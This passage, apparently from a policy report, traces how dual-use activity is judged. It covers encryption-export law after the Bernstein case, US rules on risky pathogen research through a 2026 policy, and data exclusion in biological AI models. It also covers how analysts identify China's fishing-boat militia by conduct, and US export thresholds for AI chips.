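In a 2013 report, the Dutch Royal Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW) advised the government to judge research earlier and proposed a permanent committee that scientists could consult from the funding stage onwards. KNAW argued that fixed lists could not identify risky work, and recommended that reviewers also consider whether there was a recognisable threat, how likely misuse was and how serious the consequences could be. As an example, Van der Bruggen said that the H5N1 experiment was no problem in a secure laboratory in Rotterdam but would have been extremely problematic in Damascus in 2015. The government accepted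 the reasoning about lists but declined to set up the committee, preferring to rely on safety officers in universities and the foreign ministry's export control staff.

### Bernstein and the export of source code

American officials once treated an academic publication as an arms export. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The department controlled encryption as a munition, under the same rules as weapons, and told him he would need a licence. Posting the code on the internet would have counted as an export because foreigners could read it.

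Bernstein sued in 1995, arguing that the government was licensing speech. The government replied that it was controlling what source code does, since anyone can compile it and run it to encrypt data. The State Department had already applied this distinction in 1994, when it let an engineer, Phil Karn, export a textbook with encryption code printed in it but classified a floppy disk containing the same code as a munition.

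In *Bernstein v. United States*, trial judge Marilyn Hall Patel held in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme violated the First Amendment. Licensing of civilian encryption moved to the Commerce Department late that year, but the requirement remained. In May 1999 a federal appeal court upheld her ruling two to one. The majority objected that officials had too much discretion and faced no firm deadline, and that applicants had no access to the courts.

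That decision is no longer binding on any court. The judges withdrew it when they agreed to rehear the case, and in January 2000 the government relaxed its export rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court held that year, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were lawful. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, published encryption software is still subject to export control unless its source code meets certain conditions, which now mainly involve making the code public and, for unusual encryption methods, notifying the government.

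Bernstein's case makes it legally risky for the American government to require a licence for a scientific paper. Attaching conditions to research money is much easier, and American policy on dangerous biology has mostly worked that way.

### American rules for risky biology

In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. The Fink report named seven kinds of experiment that deserved review in advance, such as those that would make a vaccine ineffective or help a pathogen spread. It relied mainly on scientists to police themselves, and proposed the advisory board that later reviewed Fouchier's paper.

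The government adopted its first formal policy on dual-use research of concern in March 2012, while the argument over Fouchier's paper continued. The policy required review of any project that involved one of fifteen listed agents and that scientists could reasonably expect to produce one of seven effects. A 2014 policy gave universities and other institutions similar duties, and guidance issued in 2017 added a review for work that might make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous. The researcher's aim mattered more under the 2017 guidance, which exempted disease surveillance and vaccine production.

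A broader policy with longer lists followed in 2024. On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy took effect, President Trump signed an executive order that called for its replacement. The order also paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", in which scientists give a pathogen new or stronger harmful properties. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the order's list of worrying results resembled earlier ones, but it also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered.

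The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came more than a year later. Dated 20 July, it abandons the list of agents. Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), written for a federation of American biology societies, describes this as a shift in focus from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of research.

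| Rule | Agent | Foreseeable result | Researcher's aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fink report, 2004 | Any microbe or toxin | Seven kinds of experiment | Does not exempt a project |
| 2012 policy | Fifteen listed agents | One of seven effects | Does not exempt a project |
| 2024 policy | Longer lists, plus any pathogen with pandemic potential | A longer list of effects | Counts when reviewers weigh benefits |
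| 2026 policy | Any biological agent | One of seven outcomes, with serious harm to society possible | Seeking a listed outcome is enough; benefits still count |

The 2026 policy covers research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" a listed outcome. An attempt to make a virus more transmissible meets this part of the definition even if it is likely to fail. Research without that aim meets it if the risk of a listed outcome is substantial or if one occurs. Fouchier's H7N9 plans, which fell outside the EU list, would have had to be checked against this definition.

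Federal agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function research. If a project could only potentially produce a listed outcome, a single independent body reviews it, normally within 90 days. The government does not expect scientists to foresee everything, but those who unexpectedly discover that their work meets the definition must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. An outcome is "potential" if experts would see a non-trivial likelihood of it, which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

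Agencies must also consider who receives the money. They cannot fund life sciences research in countries of concern, or research abroad by institutions or individuals of concern, even if the subject is harmless.

The process starts with a declaration by the lead scientist, who attests in writing whether a proposal falls within the definitions. The institution then certifies that the attestation is accurate. Unlike a bare statement of peaceful purpose, a false attestation can lead to the loss of federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Each year the review body may randomly check up to 25% of the attestations that a proposal falls outside the definitions. These checks are better at catching a scientist who misdescribes a proposal than one who honestly underestimates a risk.

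ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the health department's preparedness office, presents the new policy as a single clear standard to replace several subjective ones. Some scientists doubt that it is clear, and SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared its vague wording would complicate the rules. The term "significant negative societal consequences" covers harm to health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment, and reasonable reviewers could disagree about which experiments might cause such harm. This definition is harder to evade than the list it replaced, but also harder to apply.

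The new system was not yet running in mid-November 2026. Research that agencies had flagged was to stay paused until the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder, set its own requirements, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The notice gives agencies 120 days, which ended on 17 November, though another passage of the policy allows 180. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, still included the policy among the items to watch.

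The White House's high-risk life sciences policy has two gaps. It acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would take further legislation. It also leaves out purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless an entity of concern is involved. The policy does apply if scientists propose to make an agent that the software designed. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will instead convene a group to monitor AI in biology.

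### Biological AI models

Developers largely decide whether and how to release their biological AI models. These models learn from DNA or protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text, and researchers use them to predict the effects of mutations or design new proteins. The EU's AI Act exempts models that developers build solely for scientific research, so the declared purpose matters under that law too.

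Some developers have tried to reduce a model's dangerous capabilities by leaving some data out of training. The Arc Institute, a California non-profit, released the weights of its DNA model Evo 2 in February 2025. The training data excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the model performed poorly on them. In 2024, the American company EvolutionaryScale removed viral and toxin sequences from the training data for the open version of its protein model ESM3, and kept larger versions on its own servers.

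Unlike refusal training, excluding data keeps a model from learning the material. But an outsider with the weights can train the model further, and public databases contain many of the missing sequences. In November 2025 James Black, Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues reported that further training restored some of Evo 2's ability to predict human viruses, including ones absent from the added data. On a more practical task, the retrained model did only slightly better than chance. Boyi Wei and colleagues tested open biological models that autumn and also found that excluded knowledge could return quickly, and that some related knowledge had survived the filtering.

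These experiments measured prediction on computers. They show that a developer who publishes the weights cannot rely on the exclusion to last. They did not test whether anyone could use a retrained model to make a working pathogen, which would still take laboratory skill and materials. The exclusion can also hinder honest users, since a vaccine researcher may want the knowledge that the developer left out.

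One alternative is to control the data before developers train on it. Doni Bloomfield, Jassi Pannu and colleagues have proposed sorting biological data into security tiers, loosely modelled on laboratory safety levels. Most data would stay open, but researchers would have to apply for access to the small share that would most help a model learn what makes a pathogen dangerous. This could work for new experimental results, but it cannot withdraw sequences that databases have published for decades. Developers can also keep a model on their own servers and give access only to laboratories they have vetted.

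Another option is to check the physical step by screening orders at the companies that make DNA. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who signed a letter calling for mandatory screening, according to Nextgov. In November the NIH told the researchers it funds to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a national screening policy, starting by July 2027. Screening would catch a dangerous order whether its design came from an AI model or a textbook, if the supplier recognised the danger.

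The export exemptions can penalise more cautious developers. Under American rules, software counts as published when anyone can obtain it without restriction, so a university that posts a model's weights publicly generally has nothing more to do. If it restricts access to vetted laboratories, it can lose the exemption and must then check whether each foreign user needs a licence. Many would not, because most software can go to most countries without one, but the university would still have to check.

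## Judging by conduct: fishing vessels used as militia

Scientists usually keep their exemption from export rules by stating an intention, such as a plan to publish. Fishing crews' much older exemption from capture in war depends on what they do. It lasts while they fish and ends when they help their navy, so a warship's captain can apply it by watching the boat. China's maritime militia, which consists largely of fishing boats, shows how far outsiders can judge vessels by their conduct.

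### The law on fishing boats

In 1898, during its war with Spain, the United States captured two fishing boats off Cuba, the *Paquete Habana* and the *Lola*. The *Paquete Habana* was a 43-foot sloop with a crew of three, no weapons and a load of fresh fish. A federal court ordered the sale of both boats as prizes of war because it knew of no ordinance, treaty or proclamation that protected them. In 1900 the US Supreme Court overturned that decision in *The Paquete Habana*. It held that by long custom navies must leave unarmed coastal fishing boats alone while their crews are peacefully catching and bringing in fresh fish. A crew would lose this protection if it gave its own side's forces help or information. The custom did not cover ships that hunted whales or salted cod on the high seas.

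Hague Convention XI of 1907 turned the custom into a treaty rule. Under Article 3, in the text published by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, boats used only for coastal fishing are exempt from capture until they take "any part whatever in hostilities". The article also forbids governments from using such boats for military purposes "while preserving their peaceful appearance". If one navy hides scouts among fishing boats, its enemy has reason to suspect them all, and real fishermen suffer. The ban applies only in war, so a state that uses fishing boats to press its claims in peacetime does not breach it.

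The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1995) is a non-binding restatement of the law by lawyers and naval officers. It exempts a small coastal fishing boat from attack as well as capture if its crew keep to their normal work, submit to identification and inspection, and do not deliberately get in the way of warships. A navy may attack a boat that breaks these conditions only if it cannot capture the boat or turn it away, the breach is serious enough to make the boat a military objective, and the harm to civilians would not be disproportionate. A warship's crew can observe most of this from their own ship.

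### Who serves in the militia

China's militia members are civilians whom the state enrols, trains and calls up when needed. According to *Fishermen Until Mobilized* (Powell, 2026), China's National Defense Law lists the militia as part of the armed forces. Powell, a retired US Air Force officer, directs SeaLight, a project that tracks Chinese activity at sea. Militia fishing boats took part in China's seizure of the western Paracel Islands from South Vietnam in 1974 and obstructed US Navy ships in the 2000s.

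Since 2016 the militia vessels have been stationed mainly in the Spratly Islands, a group of reefs in the South China Sea that China, Vietnam, the Philippines and others claim. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Maritime Militia* (Poling, Mallory and Prétat, 2021) is the fullest study of them. It is a joint report of the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI), which belongs to CSIS, and the research group C4ADS. The US State Department paid for it, but much of its evidence comes from Chinese government notices, subsidy lists and local newspapers.

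| Group | Who runs the boats | How much they fish | What they do for the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional militia | Mostly state-owned companies in Hainan province | Little or not at all | Block and harass foreign vessels; some boats have water cannon and weapons stores |
| Spratly Backbone boats | Mostly private owners in Guangdong province, on heavy subsidies | Little | Anchor at disputed reefs in large groups |
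| East China Sea reservists | Working fishermen, mostly in Zhejiang province | Most of the time | Gather when the authorities call them |

Chinese documents openly describe what the first two groups do. A contract for crews on Spratly Backbone boats requires them to stay in designated waters all year, take part in training and "sovereignty defense", and help the armed forces in combat when needed. In 2017 fisheries officials in Taishan, a port in Guangdong, reminded owners of their "political responsibilities" but also told them to avoid major incidents with foreigners, which suggests that the professionals handle the rougher work. The professional unit from Sansha, a city China set up in the Paracels, has an official song in which the singers promise to be "the vanguard of rights protection" in peacetime and to fight in an emergency, as translated by Erickson (2021), a specialist on the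 militia at the US Naval War College.

China pays fishing boat owners to be in the Spratlys, whether or not they catch anything. A trawler at least 55 metres long with a powerful engine can receive 24,175 yuan a day in special fuel subsidies while it operates there. Over the required 280 days, that comes to about 6.8 million yuan, and an average boat there costs about 4 million yuan a year to run. The owner could make roughly 2.8 million yuan, or $430,000, from the subsidy alone.

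Chinese spokespeople describe the boats that worry foreigners as ordinary fishing craft. When about 200 of them gathered at Whitsun Reef in the Spratlys in 2021, China said they were sheltering from rough seas, according to Lee's *The Vanguard of the South China Sea Dispute, Maritime Militia*. Fishermen in the East China Sea traditionally travel in groups to cope with danger and share news of the catch, according to *Japan's jitters over Chinese fishing vessels reveal a guilty mind* (2026), an editorial in Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper. The editorial calls it speculation to infer militia service from large numbers and neat formations. Most Chinese boats are certainly ordinary fishing craft. More than 8,000 left ports in Fujian province at noon on 16 August 2026, when the summer fishing ban ended there, according to *中国渔船出海 日本右翼欲闯钓鱼岛 常态作业引发日方过度反应* (2026), a report on the portal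 China.com.

### How analysts classify a boat

An analyst usually starts with the boat's name. Chinese law requires a fishing boat's name to include its province, its home port and a five-digit number, so anyone who can read the hull can look the boat up. The strongest evidence is a Chinese news report or official notice identifying the boat as militia, but most boats never appear in one.

Poling and colleagues traced owners through company registers and found no link to the government for most militia boats, so private ownership is weak evidence either way. Subsidy records are more useful. Ordinary boats in the same waters receive some of the same payments, but an owner who collects the full 6.8 million yuan has almost certainly signed the boat up as a Spratly Backbone vessel. Insurance lists give the number of crew. A 58-metre boat of one common type needs about 15 people to work its nets,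 so a crew of six suggests that it is doing something else.

Hull size helps identify militia boats when no records are available. Spratly Backbone boats must be at least 35 metres long, and 38 of the 49 that Taishan's owners built between 2015 and 2017 measured 55 metres or more. AMTI's analysts count only boats 45 to 65 metres long in satellite images. Most militia trawlers are that long, while Chinese coast guard ships and other countries' fishing boats in these waters rarely are.

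Analysts then turn to signals from the *automatic identification system*, or AIS, through which most large vessels broadcast their name and position to prevent collisions. AMTI's *Behind the Curtain* describes a search through four years of these signals from more than 1,000 Hainan fishing boats. The researchers marked a boat as "likely" militia if it had broadcast from at least one known militia site, such as a Chinese island base or a reef where militia boats idle. They upgraded it to "high confidence" if it repeatedly appeared at several. The search raised the number of known and suspected Hainan militia boats from 69 in 2021 to 152, including 105 rated high confidence.

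The most telling evidence is what a boat does when it arrives. A trawler catches fish by towing a net, so a stationary one isn't fishing. Another common type attracts fish with bright lights and drops a net from long arms, and a photograph shows whether the arms are out. One idle day means little, since crews rest and wait for weather, but weeks at anchor are stronger evidence because a commercial boat loses money when it isn't fishing.

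Militia crews at anchor also tie their boats side by side in long rows, which steadies the hulls and lets people walk between them. Poling and colleagues see no commercial reason for a large fleet to do this for weeks. They also calculate that if all the boats China keeps in the Spratlys really fished there, they would soon exhaust the stock.

### Counting the boats

AMTI's *Wherever They May Roam* reported an average of 195 militia boats a day in 2023 at the reefs it monitored. The average rose to 232 in 2024 and 241 in 2025, according to AMTI's *All Together Now*. The 2025 average would have been a record even without the twelfth reef added to the survey that year. Nearly half of the boats were at Mischief Reef and Whitsun Reef.

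These are estimates from occasional photographs. Analysts look at each reef about four times a month and fill in the days between by assuming the number of boats changed steadily. If they saw 40 boats on the 1st and 56 on the 9th, they would record 48 for the 5th, whatever the actual number was. The count leaves out moving boats, boats at other reefs and boats shorter than 45 metres, and it would include a genuine fishing boat of the right length at one of the observed reefs. It is better at showing whether the fleet is growing than at giving its exact size.

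Researchers could do all this because the boats had to operate where others could see them. Photographing a reef from orbit or sailing past it did not require China's permission and revealed nothing about Chinese shipyards or naval bases. Vaynman and Volpe find that arms inspections provide too little evidence from a distance and expose too much close up, and observing the boats avoids both problems. The boats also stay for weeks, and a crew cannot easily fake the movement of a trawler with its net down without actually fishing.

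Satellite images were less useful than the researchers expected. Of the 103 militia boats they identified at Whitsun Reef, they could identify only a few from space. The Philippine and Vietnamese authorities supplied photographs of names painted on hulls, and an unnamed source supplied AIS signals that other ships had picked up at close range.

### The winter formations

On 25 December 2025, Jason Wang of the satellite analysis company ingeniSPACE noticed fishing boats forming two long, parallel, L-shaped lines in the East China Sea, about 300 km north-east of Taiwan and far from any disputed reef. Similar gatherings followed through the spring.

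| Date | Boats | Shape | Time held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 December 2025 | 1,700 to 2,000 | Two upside-down Ls, each about 400 km long | About 30 hours |
| Around 11 January 2026 | 1,000 to 1,400 | Uneven rectangle, 300 to 400 km long | More than a day |
| Early March 2026 | About 1,200 | Two parallel lines, further east | About 30 hours |
| 3 April 2026 | More than 600 | Straight line | At least 18 hours |

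The ranges reflect different counts. For December, The Maritime Executive's *Chinese Fishing Boats Assemble in Vast Formation Near Taiwan* (2026) gives 1,700. Most of the other details come from CP24's *Thousands of Chinese boats mass at sea, raising questions* (2026), an AFP report. Some of the boats in December were only 500 metres apart and held their places in near-gale winds before suddenly scattering. Other tracking firms checked the data and were confident that most of the signals came from real boats.

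Xuefei Shi, a fisheries researcher, offered an innocent explanation in SeafoodSource's *Fisheries expert questions data suggesting Chinese trawlers engaged in military exercises*. Shi pointed out that the largest cluster lay on the edge of the Zhoushan fishing zone, along the winter migration route of hairtail. Boats following the fish would stop at that edge because Chinese licences and South Korean patrols kept them from crossing it. Shi added that the published map drew each boat as a dot far larger than the boat itself, which made loose groups look like solid walls. David Kroodsma, chief scientist of the satellite monitoring group Global Fishing Watch, likewise told AFP that lines of boats usually mark a boundary that crews are not allowed to cross.

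Shi is right about the dots, and a boundary could produce a straight edge, but it does not easily explain why the boats stayed still for 30 hours in bad weather and then left together. Mark Douglas, an analyst at the tracking company Starboard, examined the same waters over the previous two years and found nothing similar. In earlier storms the boats had gone back to port. If hairtail and licences were the cause, the pattern should have appeared in those winters too.

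In May 2026 the Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun interviewed a Chinese fishing captain who called himself a militiaman and said he would sail if ordered. Powell takes the interview as confirmation that the formations were militia exercises. The interview makes that the most likely explanation, though China has never acknowledged an exercise. The ECOticias website reports that Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, responded by calling the East China Sea an important fishing ground.

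None of this shows whether each boat belonged to the militia. The New York Times, which brought the formations to wide attention, found that some of the boats had taken part in militia activities before or belonged to fleets that had. *Peoples War at Sea* (2026), a Japanese analysis published by RIPS, points out that the Times never reported that all of them were militia. China does not publish the names of most of its militia boats, so it is hard to tell whether a crew joined the line because it belonged to the militia or because an official told everyone in the port to go.

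### Where watching fails

Boats that fish on some days and serve in the militia on others are the hardest to classify. In August 2016 a captain in the Fujian port of Quanzhou landed his catch after ten days near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims as the Diaoyu. He then drove off to report to the local militia headquarters, according to an insider quoted in The Japan Times' *Behind Xi's Senkaku moves* (2016). Anyone watching him at sea would have seen him fishing. Several of the Hainan boats in AMTI's study also spent time far from any disputed reef, apparently fishing.

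Fishing can serve the state. In November 2026 SeaLight's *China's Fishing Fleet Off Vietnam* described about 100 Chinese boats that kept returning to Vietnam's exclusive economic zone, where only Vietnam may license fishing, and pushing out Vietnamese crews. The boats appear to be commercial, but their fishing also helps Beijing press its claim to the water. A test that clears any boat that is really fishing would miss this.

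Missing signals cause a different error. Analysts used to think that militia crews switched off or falsified their AIS. Evidence from Whitsun Reef suggested that many leave it on, but most boats carry a cheaper type of transmitter that satellites rarely pick up. Outside the Sansha fleet, most of the Hainan boats had gaps in their tracks that made it impossible to say how they spent most of their time at sea. A gap is therefore weak evidence of anything, because an honest fisherman with the same transmitter has the same gap.

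The other risk is false accusations, whose number grows with the size of the fleet. Wrongly flagging only 1% of the boats that left Fujian on that August day would mean accusing 80 innocent crews. Poling and colleagues treat any Chinese fishing boat photographed at Whitsun during the gatherings of 2020 and 2021 as militia with high confidence. That is reasonable for a boat that stayed for weeks, but it would also include one that really had come in to shelter. A wrongly identified crew might be boarded or arrested in peacetime and could be killed in a war.

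Chinese reporters also judge Japanese boats by their conduct. In *GT reporters accompany CCG vessel to deconstruct Japanese ships' 'holiday-provocation' pattern*, Ding and Xu (2026) argue that the fishing boat *Tsurumaru* makes political voyages to the disputed islands. They point to its owner, a right-wing member of a Japanese city council, and the Japanese coast guard vessels that escort it.

Several pieces of evidence together are more convincing than any one of them. On 16 August 2026 a fishing boat named *Minfudingyu 07902* sailed close to Taiwan's restricted waters on the Pacific side, alongside a Chinese coast guard ship and a research vessel. Taiwan's coast guard sent a patrol boat to drive it away, according to MarineLink's *China Militia Boats Expand 'Battlefield Prep', says Taiwan* (2026). It was the first known sighting of a militia boat there, according to AsiaOne's *China militia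 boat spotted for first time off Taiwan's east coast* (2026), a Reuters report. The boat's name suggests it came from Fuding, a port in Fujian, where the fishing ban ended at noon that day. Unless it held one of the special permits for sailing early, it had probably left port before it was allowed to fish.

### How governments have responded

In March 2021 the Philippines publicised the boats' presence at Whitsun Reef, releasing photographs and video that showed their names, and demanded that China withdraw them. It also sent more patrols, with ships from its coast guard, navy and other agencies making 57 visits to disputed reefs between 1 March and 25 May, compared with seven in the previous ten months, according to AMTI figures reported by Robles. By May nearly all the boats had left Whitsun, but most had only moved to nearby reefs that China occupies.

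Publicity has since made the boats less useful as a disguise. AMTI's *Dropping the Act*, on the 2024 deployments, suggests that the Chinese authorities no longer press owners to keep up the appearance of fishing. The number of boats still kept rising. A Philippine task force was still reporting 22 militia vessels in October 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *Transparency Alone Won't Deter China in the South China Sea*, whose title sums up the main criticism of Manila's policy.

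Japan has acted against particular offences, so it does not have to prove who belongs to the militia. In February 2026 it seized a Chinese fishing boat and arrested the captain for allegedly ignoring an order to stop for inspection, according to OKDIARIO (2026), which cites Reuters. China protested that the waters are in dispute. Japan's defence ministry and coast guard declined to comment on the winter formations to protect their methods of gathering information, according to New York Times extracts in Erickson (2026), *Honored to be Quoted in New York Times*.

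A large militia fleet near the Senkakus would be harder to handle. In 2016 between 200 and 300 fishing boats gathered there, and Chinese coast guard ships followed them in. Japan's coast guard can police fishermen, but its armed forces may generally use force only in response to an armed attack. A large group of fishing boats is unlikely to count as one. An article in The Japan Times (2020) argued that China's tactics test the credibility of this concept of self-defence.

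The United States has tried to stop China from benefiting by disguising militia vessels as fishing boats. In 2019 Admiral John Richardson, then head of the US Navy, warned his Chinese counterpart that Washington would treat China's coast guard and militia the same as its navy. The United States also sent an aircraft carrier to the South China Sea during the Whitsun dispute. Neither step gave American captains a rule for deciding which fishing boats are militia.

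### When a militia boat becomes a target

If war came, lawyers would disagree about whether the old exemption covers these boats. A Spratly Backbone trawler is often four times as long as the *Paquete Habana* and works far from its home port. If it is too large or works too far out to count as a small coastal boat, the law treats it as a merchant ship. An enemy navy could then capture it without proving any link to the militia, but could attack it only if it was a military objective.

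According to the commentary in *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (Doswald-Beck, ed., 1995), the drafting experts largely accepted that actions such as resisting a search, refusing to stop or sailing in a convoy with warships make a merchant ship a military objective. They argued at length over whether carrying weapons was enough, and over ships that are part of the enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining effort". The grounds in the final text include laying mines, carrying troops and helping the enemy gather intelligence. A militia crew that radioed a warship's position would probably meet the intelligence ground, even if it was also fishing.

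A second disagreement is about whether joining the militia is enough to make a fishing boat a lawful target. An analysis published by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes coastal fishing boats as protected unless they are integrated into the enemy's naval force. Since Chinese law places the militia in the armed forces, an American or Japanese lawyer could argue that joining it is enough, and that a militia boat would be a target even on a day when it only fished. The opposing argument is that a fisherman who has enrolled but not been called up is still a civilian, like a reservist at home. Poling and colleagues find that some crews wear uniforms and take orders directly from the navy or coast guard, while the status of most is deliberately unclear. Experts also disagree about whether captured crews would be prisoners of war.

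Experts began revising the Manual in 2019, and the International Institute of Humanitarian Law has since launched the drafting. Under the present text, a captain in doubt must presume that an exempt vessel is not helping the enemy. That presumption protects real fishermen, but it also lets any militia crew among them act first.

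## How export control combines the tests: AI chips

A photograph of a data centre does not show what its chips are doing, so export control officials look at what a chip can do, who will receive it and what the recipient says it is for. The United States now also looks at who rents the chips.

### The layers of dual-use law

The American and European *control lists* are published lists of goods that need a licence. Each has ten categories, such as electronics and aerospace, and both draw heavily on international groups like the Missile Technology Control Regime. In the American entry for AI chips, 3A090, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. A chip that meets the entry's technical thresholds needs a licence for certain countries even if the buyer is a hospital. EU governments can also add their own items, as the Netherlands did in 2023 for some of the chip-making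 machines that the Dutch company ASML sells.

Many entries also cover parts "specially designed" for a listed item. The missile regime uses that phrase only for parts with no other use, but the American definition first covers any part for use in a listed item, then excludes ordinary screws and washers, parts that match those of an uncontrolled product already in production, and parts developed for both controlled and uncontrolled products. A manufacturer who claims to have developed a part for both needs documents from the time of development to prove it, so a declaration made after the sale is not enough.

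For unlisted items, American end-use controls apply if the exporter has "knowledge" that the goods are going to a nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programme, or to certain military users. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it when a seller deliberately avoids finding out. The Bureau of Industry and Security publishes warning signs, such as a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers. A seller who notices one has to ask questions before shipping. In the European Union, an exporter who is aware of a forbidden use must tell the national authority, which decides whether to require a licence. Member states may extend this rule to exporters who have grounds for suspicion.

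Other controls apply to particular recipients. The US Entity List names companies and institutes that need a licence for most American goods, but a listed company can set up a subsidiary under a new name. Until September 2025 the bureau restricted only the entities and addresses on the list, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update* (2026). That month it extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but within two months it suspended the change because of trade talks with China. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027.

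The buyer may have to sign an end-user statement, which sets out who will hold the goods, where and for what purpose, and usually includes a promise not to pass them on without permission. Officials can visit the buyer before they decide on a licence or after delivery, though American officials need the commerce ministry's cooperation to do this in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) introduced a scheme that lets data centre operators apply for approval in advance. Those that meet its criteria can receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment.

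### Measuring a chip

The American rules score a chip by its *total processing performance*, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × M × L

M is how many trillion times a second the chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. These steps make up most of an AI model's computation. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step counts as two operations. L is the length of the numbers in bits. Nvidia's H100, which many companies have used to train large models, performs about 495 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or roughly 15,800.

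Multiplying by the bit length stops manufacturers from changing a chip's TPP by quoting a different kind of arithmetic. The H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about the same for both. TPP does not measure how fast a chip reads its memory or exchanges data with other chips, both of which matter when thousands of chips work on one model.

### The 2022 and 2023 thresholds

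In October 2022 the United States began to require a licence to send China any chip that had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Officials reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security gave China's military modernisation and surveillance as the reasons for the controls. In a 2024 rule it listed military uses of advanced computing, including radar, signals intelligence and jamming.

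The rule had no exemption for civilian data centres, because an army could later use their machines without replacing any parts. China's government also has a policy of "military-civil fusion", which encourages companies to share technology with the armed forces.

Nvidia responded by making versions of its chips for China that fell below the threshold. The A800 had the same TPP as the A100 but exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second, and the H800 was a similarly modified H100.

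| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed | Position under the American rules for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Licence needed from 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | Below the 2022 line, above the 2023 line |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 GB/s | Licence needed from 2022 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 GB/s | Below the 2022 line, above the 2023 line |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | Below the 2023 line; licence needed from April 2025 |
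| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 GB/s | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |

The bureau closed this gap in October 2023 by replacing the limit on link speed with one on *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without the density limit, a customer could have bought many small chips that each fell below the TPP limit and joined them together. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reported that more updates were likely at least once a year.

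The new rule did not cover chips with a TPP below 2,400 and a density below 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. It also had higher memory bandwidth than an H100, which matters a great deal when a company runs a finished model for customers. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence because of its memory and link speeds. A few months later the government agreed to let sales resume.

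Declared purpose still matters for weaker chips, because a maker's marketing can decide whether they need a licence. The 2023 rule exempts chips below 4,800 TPP if their makers do not design or market them for data centres. The exemption protects video game players. Nvidia used it to sell Chinese gamers the RTX 4090 D, a version of the RTX 4090 graphics card with its TPP cut from about 5,300 to 4,700.

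A contract manufacturer is in a weaker position because it makes what a designer orders and may not know the designer's customer. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights opened an AI processor from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, and found silicon made by TSMC, Taiwan's largest chip maker. American rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. The silicon matched a chip TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied doing business with Huawei.

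*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) then made such stories harder to use by requiring manufacturers to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip. According to a later notice by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), manufacturers could initially overcome this presumption in three ways, which depended on the chip's designer or the company that packages it. In November 2026 the bureau narrowed these options for designers based in certain countries.

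### January 2026: sales to China with conditions

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the conditions the next month. Officials now consider applications case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. These limits are just above the figures for AMD's MI325X, which the rule names along with the H200. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so a manufacturer cannot qualify by designing a new one to fit below the limits.

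| What the exporter must certify | Kind of test | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's performance is as stated | Capability | An independent American laboratory |
| China and Macau receive no more than half the TPP shipped to US customers in the same product | Volume | The manufacturer |
| American orders will not be delayed | Supply | The manufacturer |
| The chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons use | Purpose | The Chinese buyer |
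| The buyer screens its remote users and names those in China and seven other places | Recipient | The Chinese buyer |

Under the volume cap, if American customers had received 400,000 H200s, China could receive at most 200,000. Every further sale in the United States would raise the limit, so the cap keeps China's supply of a particular chip below America's without fixing a total.

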